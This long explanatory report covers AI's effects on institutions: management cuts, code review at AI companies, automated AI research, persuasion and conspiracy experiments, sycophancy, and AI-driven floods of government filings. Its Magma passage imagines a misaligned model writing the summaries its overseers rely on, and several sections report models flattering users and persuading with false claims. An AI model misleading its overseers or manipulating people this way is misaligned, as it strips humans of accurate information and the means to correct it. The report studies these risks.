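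They expect staff to make more decisions without waiting for instructions. Garicano's model suggests that this is only partly right. A record of the whole company that anyone can search makes it easier for specialists to find the information they need, but it also makes it much easier for Dorsey to inspect their projects and overrule them. He said on a podcast that ideally the company would have no layers of management and everyone would report to him.

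The essay gives no results. It says that Block is in the early stages and that parts of the new system will probably break before they work. Later profits won't easily show whether the system works either, because a company that has just cut 40% of its staff may look more profitable however it organises the rest.

Meta bet that AI would let it operate with fewer managers, but it has already partly changed its mind. In May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, with a disproportionate share of them held by managers. It also moved about 7,000 people, including some former managers, into a new Applied AI division. By September it was asking some of the division's staff if they wanted to manage people again. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, takes this from a Business Insider report that relied on four unnamed people.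 Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

The reversal was limited, since the offer was voluntary and covered one division. Meta may have found that thousands of people working with fast tools need more coordination, which would be consistent with the model, or it may have put a new division together in a hurry. Its cuts are also weak evidence about AI, because Meta had already pushed managers out in 2023, before agents could do much, and in 2026 it wanted to save money to pay for its AI investments.

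### From code to finished software

Software gives better evidence because developers leave a dated record of every change. They usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. Unlike the managers in the model, reviewers therefore check routine work as well as the hard cases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", an instruction to double output with AI. The code changes they authored rose to 2.09 times an early 2025 baseline, so the company met its target on that measure.

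Total pull requests rose further, to 3.1 times the baseline, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

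The company kept up by letting changes bypass human reviewers, who didn't get faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments, and approval took about 20% longer after the first human review. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size, so these differences don't arise merely because weaker developers used AI more.

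These figures show no sign of a collapse in quality. Reversals, in which developers undo an earlier change, grew more slowly than changes overall (1.4 times against 1.8 times per developer, at the level of AI use in April 2026). But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. The study also lacks a similar company without a mandate for comparison, so hiring or a new product could explain some of the growth. Developers whose managers count changes can also raise the count by splitting one change into two.

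*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, with records of who used which AI tools. It uses a matched event study, which pairs developers who start using a tool with similar ones who haven't and compares how their output changes around the starting date. If both groups speed up equally, the study doesn't attribute the speedup to the tool.

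Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started or worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, meaning versions for people to use. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

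Demirer and his colleagues blame the stages that still need people. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort across the whole chain, so more AI adds little unless people also do more. They also checked four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Perhaps the extra apps weren't very good, or people have limited time to spend on their phones.

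Matching can't remove every difference. A developer may start using an agent because a busy project is about to begin, which would make the agent look better than it is. Releases may also catch up later, or contain more improvements than they used to. Still, a manager who judged AI by commits would have estimated an effect six times as large as a manager who counted releases.

### Inside the AI developers

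Companies that build AI have the strongest reasons to use it and the staff most able to do so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses their public code to examine how much of the work people still check. It covers 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects, and between 54,000 and 162,000 approved pull requests per quarter. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traceable signs of AI. The real share must be higher, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

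People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor, so a minority of very active people may account for most of it. Among a group the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. However, an AI company's most important code is private, and the company may well check that code more carefully.

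Outsiders depend largely on what companies publish about their internal work. In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they aren't independent. Even if the ratings were perfect, the index wouldn't measure how much the work achieves. METR's outside estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled is consistent with the increase, but it can't confirm the 26% figure.

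OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI set this definition itself and judged that its system met it. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still be very useful, especially if the company can run thousands of copies, but the company still needs people to provide that help.

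These claims matter for plans like the one built around Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company on the verge of developing transformative AI. Readers will probably picture Magma as a large office where a researcher testing the new model finds something alarming, her team leader takes it to the chief executive, and the company decides to wait. The plan relies on middle managers who have done the work themselves and can tell when a result looks wrong.

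If AI agents lead much of the research, an alarming result may first appear in a log that nobody has time to read. The team leader gets a summary, possibly written by the same model that Magma is worried about. If that model is misaligned, its reports are least reliable when the chief executive most needs them. Fewer employees would also know enough first-hand to object, resign or warn a regulator, and a company that has removed its middle managers has fewer people whose job is to report bad news to senior management.

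Magma can lock the model away while its staff study it if humans do most of the work, but if agents write the code, watch the training runs and carry out many of the safety tests, locking them away also stops much of the safety work. Magma could go back to an older model that it trusts more, or keep enough staff in practice to do the tests by hand. Either would take preparation, and a company in a race has little reason to pay people to repeat what its agents already do.

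However, neither company claims that machines run it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and evidence from ordinary software suggests that human review and decisions can slow work down even when the tools are very fast. In the decisive period, AI may therefore do a developer's research very quickly while its leaders still take days to arrange a meeting.

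## How does AI change what the public and officials come to believe?

AI may affect a ministry's decisions even if the ministry bans it from its offices. Voters ask chatbots about the ministry's policies, campaigners use chatbots to write to it, and its staff may check a fact with one on their phones. These people's beliefs about a problem limit what the ministry can do about it.

In April 2026, Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought divided AI's possible effects on epistemics into the good, the bad and the ugly. AI can improve people's judgement, make it worse without anyone intending to, or help somebody damage it on purpose. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier, and three people use the same AI model. One resident uses it to trace the engineers' main claim back to the original measurements. Another reads a fluent AI summary that gets the height of the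 last flood wrong, and repeats the error at a public meeting. A landowner who would profit from the barrier sets up chatbots to persuade thousands of residents to support it.

Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think that whichever effect dominates early may reinforce itself. People with good information are better at recognising good sources and tools, so they can keep improving both, while people who are badly misled find it harder to notice that they are. Text written by today's models also becomes training data for later ones, which may then repeat the same errors. Early systems shape what users expect, and so what companies can sell. For example, users may come to prefer assistants that admit doubt, or ones that flatter them, depending on which they are used to.

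Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to weaken two limits on mass deception. AI can replace the many willing helpers once needed to deceive a whole population, and it may change things faster than people who notice they are being lied to can find new ways of checking. They therefore think it "decently likely" that people will become much better or much worse at working out what is true than in the past. Their evidence for the loops is mostly historical, such as the Scientific Revolution for improvement and cults for decline.

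### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. In the experiment, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

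Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques that campaigners value, such as appealing to participants' morals, did worse than only telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about participants added only about 0.4 points.

Training made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. The researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model, which anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government might therefore not need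 help from a leading AI company.

The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or in debating competitions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

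| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

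The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

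In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. Still, 1.9 points is large for a single conversation of about 14 minutes. These experiments didn't test whether the effects add up over repeated conversations, which would matter a good deal if people talk to the same system every week.

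### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments. A campaign has to persuade people to start talking to its chatbot and continue for a quarter of an hour.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a political message from accepting it, since a voter has to do the first before the second. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up.

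These chatbots may have been unusually weak. Their instructions, drawn from research on door-to-door canvassing, stressed rapport and compassion, and the bots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about that much in a single reply. A stronger chatbot would probably cost less per persuaded voter, but finding people to talk to it would be just as hard.

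A chatbot that strongly persuades a few voters can move average opinion less than an advertisement that slightly persuades many. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of voters have a chatbot conversation that moves them 13 points. Average opinion then moves by 0.13 points. An advertisement that moves viewers by only 0.3 points but reaches 60% of voters moves the average by 0.18 points.

A company doesn't have to win people's attention if they already bring their questions to its chatbot. A voter who would never open a party's chatbot may ask ChatGPT which party's tax plan would leave her better off. To influence her vote, OpenAI would only have to slant the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI suppliers could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

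Telling people that they are talking to AI doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots that claimed to be human and those that admitted to being AI. A more explicit warning may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning before the conversation cut the AI's effect by about 46%, in two experiments with 3,208 participants in total.

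People who learn to distrust chatbots will be harder to manipulate, but also harder to correct when they are wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

### Can AI correct false beliefs?

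Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known evidence of benefit in Science in 2024. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had each explain the theory and their evidence to a chatbot, which then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence alone could do little to change such people's minds. Still, "It's not a miracle cure," Costello said in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). A later check found that 99% of a sample of the AI's claims were true, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

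In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to find out why it works. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they repeated the original conversation and then removed one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

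Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the replies. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. Smaller differences between the versions could have gone undetected, but the facts fairly clearly mattered most.

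Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. Participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a committed believer at home can close the chat window.

Several other studies support the finding, although many share authors with the original. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect doesn't depend on participants knowing they are talking to a machine. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to some of the oldest and most harmful conspiracy theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

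AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told the AI to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

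There were some signs that truth has an advantage. The AI was more likely to change someone's mind completely when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on them. When a second conversation corrected the lies, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly reduced its power to debunk them. GPT-5.2, a later model, mostly refused to promote them.

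This finding probably differs from that of the British experiment, in which lying gave the AI no advantage, because the topics were different. Most arguments about tax or immigration have true facts on both sides, so a persuader rarely needs to invent any. Few true facts support the claim that the government controls people with aircraft trails, so someone arguing for it soon has to invent some. A rule that AI must tell the truth would therefore help much more against outright falsehoods than against a one-sided case for a policy.

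### Notes and deliberation

The social network X uses volunteers to add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes under the same rule. This could help because volunteers are often too slow to catch a false post before it spreads.

In *Supernotes*, an earlier experiment, Soham De and colleagues had AI combine the existing notes on a post into a new one. People preferred the new note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time. But the rating rule measures whether people who usually disagree agree that a note is helpful, which is only a rough guide to whether it is true. If AI writes thousands of notes to please the raters, it may learn to avoid claims that are true but unpopular.

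AI can also help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system for this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants wrote down their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that the group might accept. The members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

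Nothing depended on the result, and a margin of 56 to 44 isn't huge. The larger advantage is probably cost, since a council could never pay enough mediators to work with thousands of residents but could run a process like this one. The system didn't check facts, so a group that was wrong about last year's flood could have agreed on a well-written statement that was also wrong.

### News through chatbots

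The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025 surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. It found that 7% of them, and 15% of those under 25, got news from an AI chatbot each week. ChatGPT now has about three times as many users as during the survey, so these shares have probably grown. The survey figures also leave out people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page without thinking of it as a chatbot.

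The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested how accurate such answers are in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded about 3,000 answers. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. The most common weakness was sourcing, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution. A fifth had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. In a smaller BBC study a few months earlier, 51% of answers had significant problems.

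The journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. They tested consumer versions from mid-2025, and current models may do better. The study also doesn't compare chatbots with what people would otherwise have read. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues made that comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), and found that people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web themselves.

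Both findings can be true. A chatbot may explain a pension reform well and still credit a quotation to the wrong newspaper. That mistake matters because readers need the right source to check the explanation.

### Why officials are exposed too

Politicians use the same chatbots as everybody else. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These uses are not alarming, and neither man said he let AI make his decisions.

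AI can influence what a minister believes even if she never uses a chatbot. Suppose she is deciding whether to close a coal plant, and a junior official uses AI to summarise the evidence for her briefing. A think tank uses it to draft a report that reaches the same conclusion, and 500 constituents use it to improve their letters. She may think that three separate sources agree, when all of them may have repeated one mistake about the cost of replacing the plant. Three independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong together in one case in a thousand, but if they all copy one model with the same error rate, they will all be wrong in one case in ten.

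Using models from different companies protects against errors less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

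Shared models may also narrow the range of ideas. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from AI. Readers rated their stories better on average, but the stories were more alike. The same could happen to policy papers. Each would be slightly better, but a minister who read ten would see fewer options. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review of this literature, concludes that feedback between people and AI is already making ideas more uniform. It also warns that people who leave their thinking to AI may get worse at it.

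Flattery from AI makes errors harder to notice. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering model more. Powerful people already have staff who tell them what they want to hear, and an AI that does the same may look like an independent check.

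### Have the feedback loops started?

Researchers have observed parts of the loops. In an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), people looked at groups of faces and called them more sad than happy 53% of the time, when the correct figure was about half. An algorithm trained on their answers did so 65% of the time, and new participants who worked with the algorithm became more biased.

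This has also happened in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began praising almost anything. Users had rewarded flattery, so training produced more of it, much as Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt would predict. Other users complained loudly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The correction worked because the flattery was absurd, and a subtler bias might have lasted.

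The conspiracy experiments offer weaker evidence of a runaway process. The AI that promoted false theories should have lowered people's trust in AI, but it raised their trust slightly more than the AI that debunked the theories did. Much of the other evidence, however, is against a runaway process. Most persuasion faded within months, corrections worked, and at least one newer model refused to spread falsehoods that an older one had spread.

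These experiments test single links in the loops over minutes or months, whereas Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt describe a whole society over years. Stronger evidence would be successive models becoming less accurate on subjects where AI had written much of the recent online material, or honest assistants steadily losing users to flattering ones. Their argument is a good reason to watch for such changes, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a society has entered either loop.

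### Carl Shulman's case for AI advisers

The researcher Carl Shulman made a detailed case for the good outcome in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that very capable AI should change government as much as it changes engineering, because journalists, scientists, officials and voters all do mental work. It could help most with questions people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will lead to.

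His main example is Covid-19. He thinks governments with trustworthy AI advisers would have spent far more on preventing pandemics, because the expected losses justified it. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play the problem down. An AI adviser that their superiors trusted could have told them to report it, and following its advice would have protected them from blame. An AI adviser could also have warned the White House that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was holding up testing, and suggested ways to get vaccines approved months earlier.

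In this scenario, AI helps governments make better decisions even if politicians' motives stay the same. A president who wants to be re-elected learns from AI which policy will make voters better off. If the public can see the same forecast, ignoring it becomes politically risky, and a politician who follows it can partly defend the decision by pointing to the forecast if things go wrong. Shulman thinks even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they took the AI's advice seriously and were willing to switch parties.

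Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable, that many people would refuse to believe the AI, and that politics is often a conflict. For example, an opposition party could ask its own AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast social outcomes better than others, so there is something to learn, and that leaders could benefit from AI advice before the public was convinced. He said sabotage works mainly when voters blame the wrong party, which good advice would make less likely.

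AI advisers must become good enough, early enough, to help with decisions about AI itself, and people must be able to tell that the advice is honest. A government deciding how to regulate OpenAI can't simply rely on advice from ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes. Shulman suggests that leaders could rely on systems their own allies had built or inspected. If a conservative's AI and a liberal's AI gave the same answer about vaccines, both sides would have a reason to accept it.

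That reason is weaker if the two systems learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. The first condition is also harder to meet than it may seem. It is easy to train AI to write code because a computer can check a program in seconds, but nobody can quickly check whether closing the schools was right. A record of accurate forecasts would help, although it covers only questions with clear answers.

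Shulman also worries that people will use AI to protect beliefs they don't want to question. Many might want an assistant that helped them keep their faith or their politics, even though few would pay for one that openly lied to them. A dictatorship could train AI to make citizens more loyal, and its future leaders would grow up believing the propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

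For that to happen, governments would have to test advisers by something other than how convincing they are. In the conspiracy experiments, participants said the AI promoting false theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the AI correcting those theories.

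## Does faster work make an institution decide faster?

An agency that spends six months drafting a rule can save at most six months by drafting faster. The Transportation Department's 30-day target, for example, covers only the time until the draft goes to the White House.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a process takes a total time *T*, and AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster. The rest still takes (1 − *p*) × *T*, and the faster part now takes *p* × *T*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole process:

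*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much they can gain from adding processors.

A hypothetical regulation takes 24 months, six of them for drafting, so *p* is 0.25. If AI makes drafting ten times as fast, drafting takes 0.6 months and the whole regulation takes 18.6 months, which is 1.29 times as fast overall. Instant drafting would save less than three more weeks.

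If AI also tripled the speed of analysing evidence and answering comments, which take another six months, the total would fall to 14.6 months. The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change how long the others take, which isn't always true. For example, review might take one round instead of three if the draft is clear, or four if it contains invented citations.

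Much of the remaining time depends on laws, calendars and other people, and AI can't shorten it alone:

| Step | What sets its length | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal notice | American agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and most rules take effect at least 30 days after publication | The legislature, or sometimes the agency |
| A vote | Meeting dates, and the time members need to read the papers | The chair, or whoever sets the body's procedures |
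| Negotiation | How long each side is willing to hold out | The parties |
| A trial of evidence | The thing under test, since a two-year safety trial takes two years | The regulator, by accepting earlier or weaker evidence |
| A court challenge | The court's caseload | Judges, by hearing the case sooner, or the legislature, by adding judges |

American agencies can already save months without AI by skipping some of these steps when they have a good legal reason. According to the monthly count in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026), they issued 28 temporary rules in September 2026, along with eight "interim-final" rules, which invite comments only after the agency has issued them, and three "direct-final" rules, which take effect unless somebody objects.

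### How an office can do more and get slower

The public has AI too, so an office that works faster may also get more work. Suppose cases reach a benefits office at random, on average λ (lambda) a day, and join a single queue. The office can handle μ (mu) a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in days, is

*1 / (μ − λ)*

The denominator is the office's spare capacity. The office needs some because cases arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. With little spare capacity, staff are still working through one busy morning's cases when the next busy morning comes.

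At first the office can handle 100 cases a day and 80 arrive, so a case takes 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. Then AI lets the staff handle 130 cases a day, but it also lets more people apply, so 120 arrive. Each case now takes 0.1 days, or 48 minutes, which is twice as long as before, even though the office handles 50% more cases.

The office could accurately report a 50% rise in output, but its capacity may still have fallen, because staff now have only ten cases' worth of spare time a day, down from 20, to investigate a suspicious pattern or rewrite a confusing form. To get back to 24 minutes, they would have to be able to handle 140 cases a day. If arrivals stayed above 130, the backlog would keep growing until people gave up or somebody changed the rules.

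Harder cases slow decisions just as extra cases do. If 80 people a day still applied, but their AI-written letters were so long that the office could handle only 90 a day, each case would again take 0.1 days.

Real offices take weeks or months, often because they are waiting for a document or a doctor. They can also put urgent cases first, which this model doesn't allow. But an office already close to its limit generally slows down a lot when it gets a little more work.

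### Have the floods arrived?

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for cases where AI might have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They scanned 2,288 services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. In 87% of these, people had used AI to write text with little effort. Very few cases so far involve agents that fill in government websites by themselves. The researchers don't claim to prove that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT came out.

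The best evidence comes from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that people other than prisoners filed an average of 23,210 civil suits a year without a lawyer between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) counts 29,323 in 2026 up to May. The rise is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, while patent suits have hardly increased. A detector found AI-written text in one of 800 complaints from 2019–2022, but in 18% of a sample from early 2026.

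A second study, *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise, from 11.33% of federal civil filings to 16.94%. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare against. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern in nearly every state.

Local causes can also increase the number of filings. In Vermont, self-filed suits rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all the new ones asked the court to order the immigration agency to decide a stalled application. Online guides recommended drafting the complaint with AI and filing it in Vermont because the court there had a reputation for speed. An applicant who wins may get a quicker decision, but if the agency doesn't add staff, another applicant probably waits longer.

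Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic, even though the queue model predicts slower courts. One reason may be that civil filings as a whole rose by only about 14%. Judges may also be giving each case less attention. Only Congress can add judges, and they have more to read, since the number of filings, orders and other entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days rose by 158% per court.

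Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blame AI. Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In *When AI floods government services*, the Dutch research institute TNO describes a case in which a municipality and a court spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on nonexistent sources.

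British councils have a similar problem with planning. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about one application, including an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. By law, officers must consider every objection, as the Royal Town Planning Institute points out in *Are we consulting with people*.

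Other increases are small. Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 freedom of information requests in a year, up 6%, and Merton reported a 7% rise. But more of the requests may be difficult. The British information regulator says in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some misquote the law or need a lot of clarification. *Generative complaints* collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise in complaints, but called the evidence of AI's role circumstantial and anecdotal.

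American agencies received mass comments on regulations before chatbots existed. The Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million on its "net neutrality" rules, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). Software can easily group identical form letters, but AI can word each one differently. Accounting Today's *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* reports that the IRS is finding duplicates harder to spot and has no policy for AI-assisted comments.

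In 2025, opponents of a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California sent the regional air agency more than 20,000 comments through an AI-powered platform. The agency's board then rejected the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent anything, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were fake, and the board may have had other reasons for its vote.

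Employers and funders also face a flood of applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that job applications through LinkedIn had risen more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. The US National Institutes of Health found that some researchers had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and that most of these applications were apparently written at least partly by AI. It now limits each lead researcher to six applications a year.

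Many of the extra requests are probably justified. Courts dismiss roughly the same share of self-represented cases as before, and roughly the same share settle. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, interviewed an 80-year-old Vietnam veteran who used ChatGPT to write up his disability claim. Six weeks later the government raised his payments by $2,000 a month.

### Offices that cleared a backlog

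The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decided that claim, also uses AI. Its Automated Decision Support tool searches a veteran's records and summarises the evidence for the employee who decides the claim. The average claim took 141 days in January 2025 and 81 days by April 2026, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs, GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences* reported that the average was down to 77 days a few months later, and that fewer than 70,000 claims were more than 125 days old for the first time since early 2020.

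The bottleneck formula helps explain why AI could shorten the wait for VA claims considerably. A former VA official told The War Horse that about 86% of a claim's waiting time went on gathering and interpreting evidence and delivering the decision, and that the decision itself was among the quickest parts. If *p* is 0.86, doubling the speed of that work would cut the wait from 141 days to about 80. The department's secretary wants to reach 30 to 40 days, which would require doing the same work six to twelve times as fast.

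The department also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it raised compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many days AI, the hiring and the overtime each saved.

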